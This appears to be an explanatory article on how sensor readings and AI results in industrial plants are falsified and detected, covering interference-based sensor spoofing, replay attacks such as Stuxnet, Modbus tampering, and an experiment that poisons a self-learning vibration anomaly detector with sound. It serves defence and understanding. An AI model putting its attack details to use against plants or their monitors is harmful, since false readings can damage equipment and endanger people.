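# Falsified sensor readings and results in industrial AI systems, and the statistical tests that detect them

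## How do sensor readings become production decisions?

Factories, refineries, power stations and waterworks use sensors to measure temperatures, pressures, flows and vibrations. Software uses the readings to open valves, schedule repairs, and pass or reject finished goods. A growing share of that software is artificial intelligence (AI), mostly models trained on past plant data to predict failures, estimate quantities or recommend actions. The machines, sensors and control computers are together called operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the company's office computers.

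Someone who can change the readings a plant relies on can change what the plant does without touching the machinery. False readings can also hide damage while it happens, as they did when the Stuxnet worm attacked Iranian uranium centrifuges. Passwords, firewalls and encryption make tampering harder, and statistical tests help detect it. The tests compare a reading with what an engineer would expect from the physics of the process, the sensor's normal behaviour or past records, and raise an alarm when the gap is too large. They have limits, because sensors also break and age, processes change, and a well-informed attacker can choose false values that look ordinary.

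### The path of one reading

The running example is an industrial oven that cures painted parts. A controller holds it at 200 °C, and a probe measures the temperature once a second. Even when the oven is at exactly 200 °C, the readings vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. We assume that the errors follow a normal distribution and are independent from one second to the next. About two-thirds of the readings then fall between 199.5 and 200.5 °C. These assumptions seldom hold for real sensors, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow.

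NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards institute's handbook on protecting industrial plants, defines a sensor as a device that produces a voltage or current representing a physical property. The oven probe therefore produces a small voltage. A converter turns that voltage into a digital value, and a formula turns the digital value into degrees, which is when the figure "200" first appears.

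The formula may also use readings from other sensors. *AquaSense-ICS* (Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati, 2026) describes a small water-monitoring station that calculates dissolved solids by scaling a probe voltage and dividing by a temperature correction of 2% per degree above or below 25 °C. The temperature comes from a separate sensor in the air above the water. A false air temperature of 35 °C in place of 25 °C would therefore lower the reported solids by a sixth, even if the water probe were untouched.

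The oven reading next goes to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small computer that reads sensors and controls machines. The PLC compares the reading with the set point of 200 °C and adjusts the heater power. The probe, PLC and heater form a control loop, which repeats for as long as the oven runs. NIST notes that loops can be nested, with the measurement in one loop determining the set point of another. A false oven temperature can therefore affect equipment not directly connected to the oven probe.

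The PLC also sends the reading over the plant network to the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, the software operators use to monitor and control the plant. The SCADA system sends a copy to the historian, a database of time-stamped readings. A maintenance model might read several months of oven temperatures and heater currents from the historian and estimate that the heating element has 40 days left. A planner uses the estimate to book a repair. By then the original voltage has passed through half a dozen stages, any of which can introduce a wrong value.

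| Place on the path | Form of the oven reading | Who receives a value falsified there |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A voltage that depends on heat | The PLC and everything after it |
| Wire and converter | A voltage, then a digital value | The PLC and everything after it |
| PLC | A temperature in memory | The control logic and everything after it |
| Network from PLC to SCADA | A message | Operators, historian and models, but not the control logic |
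| Historian | A time-stamped record | Models that use past data, and later investigators |
| Output of the model | "40 days left" | The planner, or the next program |

The distinction between the third and fourth rows matters most for the product. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020), a study of how attackers evade plant anomaly detectors, separates false values inside the control loop from false values that enter between the controller and the detector. Suppose an oven is set to 200 °C and an attacker adds 2 °C to the reading inside the loop. The PLC receives 202 °C and reduces the heat until the reading returns to 200 °C. The oven is now at 198 °C, but every screen shows 200 °C. If the attacker adds the 2 °C after the PLC instead, the oven stays at 200 °C while the screens show 202 °C. That does no physical harm by itself, but an attacker who also controls the heater can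 falsify readings at the same point to show a steady 200 °C while the oven overheats.

Falsification at the second position can, in principle, be detected by comparing the supervisory records with the control-level records. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) models it as a "split view", in which the supervisory records look normal but the control-level records keep the attack values. When the falsification happens inside the loop, both sets of records contain the same false temperature.

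### What AI does with the readings

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, sorts industrial AI by its place in the plant hierarchy. Companies typically use predictive models on the plant floor and in site-wide supervision, and large language models in the business systems above, often with exported plant data.

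Process control is closest to the machinery. According to CISA, some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models for jobs such as balancing loads or spotting anomalies. Other controllers are trained through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that usually takes place in a simulation. Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026), in *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry*, warn that simulations never quite match the factory, so a robot arm that grips well in simulation may misjudge its grip in the factory. An AI controller can therefore act wrongly on true readings, which complicates any later search for false ones.

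Predictive maintenance works on a longer timescale. Chigullapally and colleagues describe a model that learned from three years of data on an industrial press, including motor speed, oil level, pressure and temperature, and predicted breakdowns up to a month ahead. Such models often estimate remaining useful life, which is how long a machine can run before it needs repair. CISA gives a fictional example in which a model should predict a generator's failures 30 days in advance, and names premature replacement as the risk if the model is wrong. If a model instead misses a coming failure, the failing machine stays in service.

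In visual inspection, the sensor reading is an image. Chigullapally and colleagues give the example of a production line for disposable gas lighters, where cameras photograph each lighter and a neural network looks for cracks and misaligned parts. The result that matters downstream is whether the lighter passes or is rejected.

Some quantities have no sensor, so engineers estimate them from other readings with a model called a soft sensor. For example, a soft sensor can use the air temperature in a paint oven, the belt speed and the thickness of a part to estimate how far the paint has cured. Any error in those readings carries over into the estimate, which may go straight into a control loop as though it were a measurement.

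The last step in the path is the language-model agent, software that takes actions as well as producing text. At the oven, an agent might read the 40-day estimate and the maintenance log, open a work order for a new heating element and book a technician. CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants, but a work order is administrative and easier to delegate. The agent may never receive the raw temperatures behind the estimate. Anyone who can alter the estimate can redirect the repair without entering the control network.

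### How a value can be false

Write the reported temperature in second *k* as

*y*ₖ = *x*ₖ + *v*ₖ + *a*ₖ

where *x*ₖ is the true temperature, *v*ₖ is the ordinary sensor noise and *a*ₖ is an error that somebody has added. In an honest plant *a*ₖ is zero. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of resilience in computer-controlled physical systems, describes sensor attacks in the same way, as an extra term in the measurement equation.

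*Sensor spoofing* means making a sensor, or the channel that carries its signal, report a value that differs from the true value in the process. The attacker may act physically on the probe or change the signal after it leaves the probe.

*False data injection* means adding chosen errors to measurements before a program uses them. The simplest error is a constant offset. *Graph-Native Attention Acceleration for Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives ±2 °C on a temperature signal as a typical case. Neji and colleagues use offsets of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations of each signal's normal variation, which would be 0.25 to 1 °C on the oven. Their stealthier version also trims any value that would leave the normal operating range, so the readings never set off a simple high-low alarm. Erba and Tippenhauer use "false data injection" only for slow changes and call a constant offset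 "bias injection", but the broader definition above covers both.

In a *replay attack*, recorded normal data replace live data while someone disturbs the process. Neji and colleagues write this as *y*ₖ = *x*ₖ₋Δ, where the delay Δ is at least as long as the attack, so the recording ends before the attack begins and contains only normal operation. Replayed oven data have the right average and scatter because they are real oven data from an earlier time.

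An attacker can also *add noise*. Random errors that average zero don't change the mean temperature, but they widen the scatter. If the added noise has a standard deviation of 1 °C, the total standard deviation rises from 0.5 °C to about 1.1 °C, because variances add (√(0.25 + 1) ≈ 1.12). A real shift of 1 °C is then less than one standard deviation instead of two, which makes it harder to detect.

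A *falsified output* is a result altered by someone after a model or other program computed it and before the next component or person received it. For example, someone changes the estimate of 40 days to 140, or "reject" to "pass". Checks on the sensors will not detect the change, because the readings were true and the model worked correctly. A correct calculation on false readings can produce the same wrong figure, but it needs a different repair.

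### Attack, fault and drift

Intent distinguishes an attack from a fault, but a temperature reading does not show intent. NIST classifies the sources of trouble in a plant as adversarial, accidental, structural or environmental. An operator who types 100 instead of 10 as a set point is an accidental source, and a sensor that fails with age is a structural one.

Drift is a gradual, non-malicious change in a sensor or process that shifts its normal data. The oven probe's readings may drift a little high over the years, or a new paint may change how much heat the parts absorb. Erba and Tippenhauer point out that sensor drift can set off false alarms because the detector still relies on old statistics. CISA warns that models can also lose accuracy when the plant produces data unlike their training data.

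The data set of Neji and colleagues shows how attacks and faults overlap. They class a slowly growing error as an attack, and white noise, sudden spikes and readings stuck at full scale as faults. Their drift attack is a straight ramp that ends between one and three standard deviations from the truth. On the oven, it would end 0.5 to 1.5 °C off, and an ageing probe could produce the same ramp. An attacker could also add white noise. The researchers labelled each disturbance according to what they meant it to represent, and nobody in a working plant has that information.

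Faults can also go unnoticed when no one is trying to hide them. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, mention short circuits between the lines of a solar array, which in weak sunlight may draw too little current to melt the protective fuse. They stress that an anomaly detector shows only that something is abnormal. If operators mistake an attack for a fault, they may replace a healthy sensor and leave the intruder in the network. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2025) likewise warns that the wrong corrective action can add to the damage. Without other evidence, a fault is the better guess, since NIST observes that anomalies detected by a digital twin (a running software copy of a plant) most often point to maintenance or failure.

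### The vocabulary of testing

A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, the assumption that nothing is wrong. For the oven, the null hypothesis is that readings scatter around 200 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The test then computes a score, here the distance of a reading from 200 °C. More elaborate tests use a *residual*, the difference between the measured value and the value that a model of the process predicts. If the score passes a *threshold*, the test raises an alarm. An alarm means that such a reading would be rare if nothing were wrong, but it does not identify the cause. The absence of an alarm does not prove that the reading is genuine.

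With a threshold of 1.5 °C, or three standard deviations, noise alone triggers an alarm in 0.27% of genuine readings. At this *false-alarm rate*, the oven's 86,400 readings a day produce about 233 false alarms. The *average number of readings between false alarms* is often more useful. Here it is 1 divided by 0.0027, or about 370 readings, which takes about six minutes at one reading a second.

*Power* is the chance that the test raises an alarm when a falsification is present. If an attacker adds 2 °C between the PLC and SCADA, the controller does not react and the reported readings scatter around 202 °C. Each reading then has an 84% chance of crossing the upper limit of 201.5 °C. With an offset of only 0.5 °C, the chance falls to 2.3%. Machine-learning papers usually call this quantity recall, and Erba and Tippenhauer prefer it to accuracy, which can mislead when attacks are rare. In the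 data of Neji and colleagues, 10% of the real samples are under attack, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have 90% accuracy on them but zero recall.

*Detection delay* is the time from the start of an attack to the first alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay, by an amount that depends heavily on the size of the falsification. In the delays below, the first false reading counts as one second.

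| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay, offset of 2 °C | Average delay, offset of 0.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 6 minutes | 1.2 seconds | 44 seconds |
| 2.0 °C | 4.4 hours | 2 seconds | 12 minutes |
| 2.5 °C | 20 days | 6.3 seconds | 8.8 hours |

The highest threshold is clearly the best choice for the large offset, since it removes nearly all the false alarms and delays detection by only a few seconds. It detects the small offset too slowly to be much use if each batch of parts spends an hour in the oven, though a maintenance planner who can wait a month could accept the delay. CISA tells plant owners to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives. If someone falsifies the oven data once a year, the lowest threshold gives about 85,000 false alarms for each real event, and the highest gives 18.

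### What a signature proves

A *digital signature* is a cryptographic code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that others can check. According to NIST, it assures that the claimed signer signed the data and that nobody has changed them since. Even this limited assurance would help many plants. According to the same guide, many OT protocols have no authentication at any level, so attackers may be able to replay, modify or spoof data.

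But a signature protects a reading only from the moment the PLC signs it. If the oven probe has drifted by 2 °C, the PLC will sign the wrong temperature and the signature will be valid. An intruder who controls the PLC can also make it sign invented values with the PLC's key, and those signatures will be valid too. A signature alone doesn't stop a replay either, because yesterday's signed reading still has a valid signature today. The receiver also needs proof that the reading is fresh, such as a counter or time stamp inside the signed message.

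Engineers can start protecting readings closer to the probe. *Fingerprinting Analog IoT Sensors for Secret-Free Authentication* (2020) describes the usual gap, in which a device encrypts its traffic to the cloud but the wire between sensor and device stays open to manipulation. *SensorGuard-RV* (2026) proposes to close much of this gap inside the device by encrypting and authenticating each measurement before it crosses the internal wiring and memory. The processor accepts the value only after checking that it is authentic and fresh. An attacker with access to that wiring or memory can still withhold a reading but cannot pass off a forged one.

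No such scheme covers the first step, from heat to voltage. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, call it a process that "fundamentally cannot be authenticated". *Sensor Security* (2022) explains that the sensing element converts whatever reaches it and cannot separate genuine inputs from fake ones. The oven's air carries no cryptographic signature, so a reading of 200 °C can only be checked against something else, such as the heater power, earlier readings or a second thermometer.

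## How can a sensor be made to report a false value?

An attacker who targets the first step, from heat to voltage, needs no access to the plant's network. The simplest method is to change what the sensor touches. *On Sensor Security in the Era of IoT and CPS*, a 2020 survey by Panoff, Dutta and colleagues, describes someone who heats the air near a thermometer that monitors a house. The thermometer correctly measures air that no longer represents the house. A stream of cool air on the oven probe would work the same way, and the PLC would respond by overheating the parts.

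Other attacks use energy that the sensor was never meant to measure. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of weaknesses in sensor hardware, calls the intended link between a physical quantity and a number "in-band" and every unintended link "out-of-band". An out-of-band signal may be the right kind but too strong or too fast for the design, as when ultrasound enters a microphone. It may also be a different kind, as when sound shakes an accelerometer or a radio wave induces a current in a wire. Either way, the false part (*a*ₖ in the measurement equation) is already in the voltage before the PLC signs the reading.

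### What goes wrong at each stage

The *transducer* is the part that responds to the physical quantity. Many vibration sensors are MEMS accelerometers, microscopic silicon devices in which a tiny mass hangs on springs. Acceleration displaces the mass, and a circuit reads the displacement. Sound displaces it too, and does so strongly near the pitch at which the structure naturally resonates. *Siren Song* (2025), a study of motion sensors in headsets, gives the measured acceleration as

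*ŝ*(*t*) = *s*(*t*) + *A*₀*s*ₐ(*t*)

where *s* is the true acceleration, *s*ₐ is the part due to sound, and *A*₀ expresses how much the sound weakens on its way to the sensor. The circuit receives only the sum. Light sensors have a different weakness. Enough light drives them to their maximum output, and they stay there for as long as it lasts.

The transducer's signal then travels along a wire to the *amplifier*. If the oven probe is a thermocouple, that signal is less than a hundredth of a volt, and the wire also acts as an antenna for electromagnetic waves. An ideal amplifier would multiply every input by the same factor. A real one adds a small squared term, so that an input *x* produces *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*². Suppose the interference is a wave, *x* = *V* cos *ωt*. Its average is zero, but the average of its square is not:

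*a*₂*V*² cos² *ωt* = *a*₂*V*²/2 + (*a*₂*V*²/2) cos 2*ωt*

The first term on the right is constant, so a rapid oscillation produces a steady offset that looks like a slightly hotter or cooler oven. Engineers call this effect rectification. Doubling the amplitude of the wave quadruples the offset. An amplifier can also run out of range and clip its signal, which shifts the average if it clips the peaks more than the troughs.

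The *filter* should remove rapid fluctuations and pass slow ones, because real temperatures change slowly. It weakens fast interference but never removes all of it. It also cannot remove a constant offset that the amplifier has already created, because it passes constant signals along with slow ones.

The last stage is *sampling*, in which the converter reads the voltage only at regular intervals. If a disturbance completes a whole number of cycles between readings, every reading falls at the same point in the cycle and the record shows a constant error. If it completes a whole number plus a tenth, the record shows a slow wave that repeats every ten readings. This is called aliasing, and a good filter ahead of the converter prevents most of it. SecurityWeek's *ADC Attack Shows Why Inputs Should Be Validated in ICS* reports a warning from researchers that attackers could cause physical damage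 by exploiting the way plants use these converters.

### Chosen values, noise and saturation

*SoK* (Jiang, Long and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 80 studies of deliberate electromagnetic interference, distinguishes attacks that disrupt a device from attacks that control it. To disrupt a device, an attacker mostly needs to deliver enough energy to the right place, but to control it, the attacker must also match the timing of the sampling and adjust the strength of the interference so that the converter records the intended value. A disrupted oven probe might jump between 150 and 260 °C or stick at the top of its range, while a controlled one would read 203 °C and appear to work normally.

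Injected noise lies between these cases because it can leave the readings plausible but much less informative. In the previous section, noise with a standard deviation of 1 °C raised the total scatter from 0.5 to about 1.1 °C. If the errors are independent, estimating the average temperature with a standard error of 0.1 °C now takes 125 readings instead of 25.

The same device can suffer either kind of attack. In *Trick or Heat?* (2019), Tu, Rampazzi and colleagues directed interference at the heated nozzles of two 3D printers. One signal made the displays show zero, and the printers reported that the nozzle was disconnected. A different signal made one printer show 10 °C above the true 23 °C, with no error message.

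### Experiments on temperature and touch sensors

The printer test was one of a series that Tu and colleagues ran seven years ago on equipment that measures or controls temperature. They did not touch or reprogram the devices. They recorded the largest false change in the reading they could produce from 10 centimetres away, and the greatest distance at which they could still change it by half a degree.

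| Device | Largest false rise | Largest false fall | Greatest distance for a 0.5 °C change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory oven | 42.4 °C | 2.8 °C | 3.3 m |
| Laboratory refrigerator-incubator | 0.9 °C | 3.3 °C | 0.6 m |
| Thermal test chamber | 3.35 °C | 2.88 °C | 0.3 m |
| 3D printer nozzle | 10 °C | none reported | 0.25 m |

At a distance of one metre, the laboratory oven's reading still rose by 5.6 °C. An error of that size would be 11 standard deviations on the paint oven in the running example. Because the error arises inside the control loop, the paint oven would settle at 194.4 °C. In a test on an infant incubator, Tu and colleagues did let the controller act on false readings, and the cabin cooled from 36 to 29 °C without an alarm sounding.

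In theory, the offset falls with the square of the distance, but measurements show that this rule is rough. Interference from three metres away lowered the reading of one unshielded thermocouple by 56 °C. At 10 cm, the rule predicts a drop 900 times as large, or about 50,000 °C, but the measured drop was 909 °C. Even that drop would put the reading of a room-temperature thermocouple below absolute zero, so a simple range check would reject it. One circuit with a platinum resistance probe showed no stable change until the researchers connected the interference directly to its terminals.

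*Attacks on analog sensors in OT*, a commentary by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, notes that process sensors often contain the same kind of amplifier and send readings to PLCs and operator screens. This makes the weakness plausible in a plant, but confirming it would require a test on installed sensors.

Much of the newer work concerns robots. In *GhostTac*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 15 commercial touch sensors from eight manufacturers and could falsify the readings of all of them without contact. These sensors measure pressure on a grid, one line at a time. By timing interference to that scan, the researchers could raise or lower the reported force and choose where on the grid it appeared. They succeeded in every laboratory trial of this kind. In the grasping tests, robot hands damaged fragile objects or failed to hold them. Interference on the sensor's data line only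 stopped the sensor from working.

*PhantomTac* (2026) describes an attack in which someone places a magnetic tag on an object or its packaging, and the tag falsifies the reading of a robot's magnetic touch sensor when the robot grips the object. Nobody needs to be present to trigger the attack, so the tag could be attached before the goods reach a warehouse or packing hall.

Sensors that count pulses, such as encoders that measure shaft speed, can also be made to report false values. In *PowerRadio*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2024) sent interference through the shared ground wire of a building's electrical system and tested 17 sensors, including encoders, accelerometers and vibration sensors. Depending on the circuit, they could add a constant offset, a regular wave or false pulses. False pulses from a wheel-speed sensor made a simulated car lose control of its speed. On a conveyor, extra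 pulses would make the belt appear to run faster than it does.

### A detector that learned from false vibration

False readings can do damage long after they stop if a model has learned from them. Ino, Yoshida and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector*, using a small stand-in for a factory machine. They glued two identical cooling fans together, mounted a MEMS accelerometer on top and fixed a weight to one blade of the upper fan. They ran only the lower fan to represent normal operation and only the unbalanced upper fan to represent a fault, which added a distinct peak to the vibration spectrum.

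The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. After training on normal vibration, it rebuilds such vibration well but unfamiliar vibration badly, and the mismatch between input and output is the test score. The design suits machines that learn on site because a small computer can update the network with each new measurement without storing the old ones.

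Many machines have more than one normal state, such as a slow and a fast speed, so the system can hold several networks. During training it compares the running average of incoming data with the average of the data it has already learned. The researchers scaled this distance to start at 1 and set the limit at 2. Beyond the limit, the system assumes that the machine has entered a new normal state and trains another network on it. In service, it uses whichever network gives the smallest mismatch:

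*e* = min(*e*₁, *e*₂, …)

With a fixed threshold, an extra network can therefore remove alarms but never add one.

In the trial without an attack, the system learned the normal fan's vibration and later flagged the unbalanced fan. In the second trial, the normal fan ran throughout training, and partway through the researchers played a sound at the accelerometer. They had already found that the sound's pitch and loudness set the position and height of a false peak in the spectrum, so they could imitate the unbalanced fan's peak. The distance passed 2, and the system trained a second network on the false vibration. When the researchers later ran the unbalanced fan with the sound off, the second network rebuilt its vibration with little error, and the system reported "normal".

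By then the accelerometer's readings were accurate, and a check on them would have found no falsification because the damage was in the trained model. The one visible trace was that the system finished training with two networks, although the fan had only one normal state. Ino and colleagues assume that the user does not look at the training, which is realistic for a device sold as self-configuring, but a technician who knew the machine could have noticed the extra network.

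The experiment covered one fan assembly, one normal state and one fault. The researchers ran the analysis on an ordinary computer instead of the small device the method is intended for, and they set the alarm threshold by hand. They also used audible sound, and this accelerometer was more sensitive to it than to ultrasound. People in a loud factory might not notice the sound, but machine noise could also spoil the imitation. The experiment shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work on a real press or pump.

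### Inspection cameras

A camera's picture can be wrong in the same ways. *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) shows that electromagnetic interference can make a camera lose a row of pixels, which leaves a coloured strip across the image. In tests by Jiang, Ji and colleagues, interference through the ground wire put stripes on a surveillance camera's picture. A face detector then missed an intruder's face, and an object detector missed the intruder.

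Neither experiment involved a production line, but the kind of failure matters on one. If the classifier on the gas lighter line from the previous section passes every lighter in which it finds no crack, a missed detection lets a cracked lighter through. If it must instead recognise a lighter as intact before passing it, the same stripes would more likely make it reject good lighters, which wastes product but is safer.

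Lighting can have a similar effect without any electronics. Panoff and colleagues recount an earlier experiment in which infrared light caused a camera's automatic exposure to blind the camera. People cannot see infrared light, so an inspector beside the line might notice nothing. Strong glare on a shiny part can also saturate the pixels around a crack, and later processing cannot recover detail the camera did not record.

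A marked object can make the classifier err even though the camera works properly. Panoff and colleagues describe how small, calculated changes to an image's pixels can greatly change a neural network's answer. A pattern printed on a part could have the same effect if it still worked when the angle and light changed. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on self-driving vehicles, reports a patch that does nothing alone but causes errors when sound disturbs the camera's stabiliser. That attack usually wouldn't apply to an inspection camera on a rigid mount, which usually has no stabiliser.

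Random damage to an image is a less reliable attack than a calculated change. Xiao and colleagues point out that neural networks tolerate a good deal of noise, so an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer usually has to know or discover the model's weaknesses.

### What the attacker needs, and what hardware can prevent

Most of these attacks require a person, or a device they have left behind, to be close to the sensor. In the studies that Xiao and colleagues reviewed, sound affected motion sensors from at most 7.7 metres, and radiated electromagnetic interference generally worked only within about ten centimetres. Interference that travels along cables reaches further. Xiao and colleagues also caution that researchers tend to choose conditions that favour success. The attacker also needs to know the sensor model and usually needs to have studied an identical one. Tu and colleagues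 assume that the attacker can see the temperature display or indicator lights as well. An employee or contractor could meet these requirements much more easily than a distant intruder.

Shielding is the obvious defence. A metal enclosure blocks electromagnetic waves, but it needs openings for displays, buttons and ventilation. The laboratory oven in the 2019 tests had metal panels and foil around most of its sensor wire, but interference still entered through the gaps. *Banshee* (2026), a study of stabilised cameras, lists foam and other acoustic barriers as defences against sound, but they add weight and cost, and a strong enough sound may still get through.

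Filters help most when placed before the amplifier, because they can weaken the wave before it becomes an offset. Even there, they are less effective with thermocouples. An amplifier measures the difference between two wires, so interference that affects both equally should cancel, but a thermocouple's wires are made of different metals, so the cancellation is incomplete. Manufacturers must already test most electronics for electromagnetic compatibility, but Jiang, Long and colleagues find that devices with this protection remain vulnerable to interference designed to defeat it.

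Taking samples at slightly random times counters aliasing, because the samples no longer fall at the same point in a disturbance's cycle. The constant error becomes scatter, which is easier to notice and to average out. Random timing doesn't help against rectification, because that offset is already constant when it reaches the converter.

A second sensor is useful only if the attack affects it differently. In the thermal test chamber, two thermocouples in different places shifted by similar amounts, so comparing them would have revealed little. Sensors of different types on separate cables work better together. Models that combine many inputs have a related weakness. Kurniawan (2024), in *Network Forensics of Ransomware and Sensor Integrity in Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker who controlled one of three body-worn devices could change a model's classification of the wearer's activity.

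Engineers can also measure the interference. Xiao and colleagues describe a dummy sensor that has the same electrical weaknesses as the real one but doesn't respond to the quantity being measured, so any signal on it must come from something else. Tu and colleagues built a prototype receiver that sits beside the temperature sensor to detect interference in the bands that affect the sensor, and it picked up an attack signal from three metres away. Both methods require knowing in advance which interference matters, and neither would detect cool air blown on the oven probe.

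## How are readings and results falsified between components?

An attacker with access to a plant's software can change a reading after the converter has produced it, while it is in the PLC's memory or being sent to another computer. This does not require going near the sensor, and it is more precise than inducing a voltage in a wire because the attacker can set an exact value, such as 200.3 °C.

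A PLC stores the latest oven temperature in memory, where its control logic uses it and other devices can request it over the network. Many of those requests use Modbus, a 1979 protocol that, like many other plant protocols, has no authentication. *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024) reports that more than 46,000 Modbus devices are exposed to the internet.

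An intruder can change the reading itself or a setting that affects it. Suppose someone makes the scale factor that converts the probe's signal to degrees 1% too high. Near 200 °C this has almost the same effect as a 2 °C offset inside the control loop, and the oven settles at about 198 °C. Unlike an offset, this error shrinks as the temperature falls. At 20 °C it is only 0.2 °C, less than the ordinary noise, so a technician who checked the probe in a cold oven would probably miss it.

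A false reading that never changes does more harm, because the control loop can correct errors only while the reading responds to the heater. If the PLC receives 205 °C whatever the oven's temperature, it keeps reducing the heater power, and the oven cools to room temperature. If it receives a constant 195 °C, it raises the heater to full power.

### Replay and Stuxnet

A replay also breaks the link between the reading and the process, but this is harder to notice because a recording of the oven includes even the small dips when cold parts enter. For example, someone could play such a recording while running the heater at full power.

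The PLC can still shut the heater down if the recording replaces live data only between the PLC and the SCADA system. If the recording replaces the readings before the control logic uses them, the PLC's shutdown rule also receives normal data. A separate thermostat with its own connection to the heater would still work in both cases.

Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel created, is the best-known replay attack. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, an agent secretly installed it at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in the autumn of 2007. It raised the pressure inside centrifuges and made them spin out of control, while showing operators data recorded during normal operation. It did the damage slowly so that engineers would struggle to find the cause.

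Stuxnet remained undetected for three years. It was discovered after it had spread to computers outside Natanz and made them crash, and the plant's own readings played no part in the discovery. Several detection methods exploit the fact that a recording cannot respond to anything the operators do after it was made.

### Which attacks falsified measurements?

Many attacks on industrial equipment consist of harmful commands and involve no false readings. The table compares Stuxnet with four later cases.

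| Incident | What operators or controllers received | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, from 2007 | Recorded normal data | Gradual damage to centrifuges |
| District heating, Lviv, 2024 | Cold water reported as hot (disputed) | Loss of heating |
| PLCs in the United States, 2026 | Altered displays and missing alarms | Disruption in some cases |
| Fuel tank gauges in the United States, 2026 | Altered tank readings, according to unnamed sources | None known |
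| Refrigeration in Europe, 2026 | No false readings reported | Freezers as hot as 50 °C, spoiled food |

The refrigeration attacks are the simplest cases. *'Of extreme gravity'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that hackers forced refrigerators and freezers at about 700 French supermarkets into defrost mode over one night in October 2026. A second wave on 2 November reached at least 115 supermarkets in seven other countries. That night, intruders also changed cold-room temperatures at three sites of the French blood service, which reported no loss of blood products.

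True readings seem to have limited the harm. Monitoring systems at 13 Irish stores raised the alarm and staff took chilled and frozen food off sale, according to Move the Needle's *Supermarket fridge cyberattacks expose refrigeration security risks* (2026). US agencies have since warned that such attacks can leave operators unable to see current temperatures. A blank screen at least shows that something is wrong, but with a false reading of −20 °C the food would have spoiled unnoticed.

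The heating failure in Lviv, Ukraine, is much more likely to have involved false measurements. Dragos, an industrial security company, received details of the attack from Ukraine's security service. Graham and colleagues at Dragos report that attackers sent Modbus commands to the heating controllers on 22 and 23 January 2024. The attackers replaced the controllers' internal software with an older version that lacked the monitoring functions the plant used, so operators could no longer monitor the process. They also made the controllers report inaccurate measurements. SecurityWeek says the controllers reported cold water as hot, and a later Dragos summary says the heating equipment therefore failed to switch on. More than 600 apartment buildings lacked proper heating in sub-zero weather, and repairs took almost two days.

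If that account is right, the harmful commands were the ones that falsified the measurements. The system responded as designed to water that already appeared hot, so the intruders did not have to order the heating off.

*FrostyGoop. A second look at the Lviv heating incident*, a comparison by Trout, a company that sells network security, describes a competing account from SCADASEC. According to that account, the damage affected 324 heating units, all of which had heat again within 13 hours. The account also holds that the controllers mainly read heat meters and that there is no clear evidence they controlled anything. If they controlled nothing, false readings could not have stopped the heating.

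SCADASEC also objects that the only relevant network address in the malware's files belonged to a device in Romania. That weakens the link between Lviv and FrostyGoop, the malware Dragos holds responsible. It weakens the claim about false measurements less, since Dragos based that claim on the Ukrainian investigation. MITRE's *FrostyGoop Incident* (2024), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, repeats the claim but seems to rely on Dragos, so it adds little independent support. False measurements remain the more likely explanation, but the public evidence is not conclusive.

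The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory by several agencies, describes intrusions at US water, energy and government facilities since at least March 2026. The attackers manipulated data on operators' displays and disabled alarm and shutdown logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning. At one site, they kept most of the PLC's program working but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits.

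"Manipulated" could cover anything from plausible but false pressure readings to vandalism. After attacks on US water utilities in 2023, the equipment displayed an anti-Israel message, which operators would not mistake for a reading. The disabled alarms are a clearer case of falsification. Operators take silence to mean that all is well, so suppressing an alarm gives them a false result even if every number on the screen is correct.

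The tank gauge case comes closest to pure falsification. In *Hackers have breached tank readers at US gas stations*, a May 2026 CNN report, Lyngaas cites unnamed sources who said hackers had changed some displayed readings without changing the amount of fuel. The intrusions caused no known damage, but the same access could in theory hide a leak. CISA and seven other agencies confirmed in June that intruders had compromised and modified gauges. The agencies listed altered tank volumes only as a possible effect, so the evidence that readings were falsified still comes from CNN's sources.

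### fast16, malware that changed the answers

Attackers also target computed results. In 2005, someone built malware, now known as fast16, to falsify the results of engineering simulations. The first public analysis of it was *fast16* (2026), a report by the security company SentinelOne.

The name fast16 had surfaced in 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One file listed software that the agency's operators might find on a target's computer. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found a copy of the malware in 2019 but could not work out its purpose for years. He and Vitaly Kamluk, an independent researcher, eventually did so with the help of AI.

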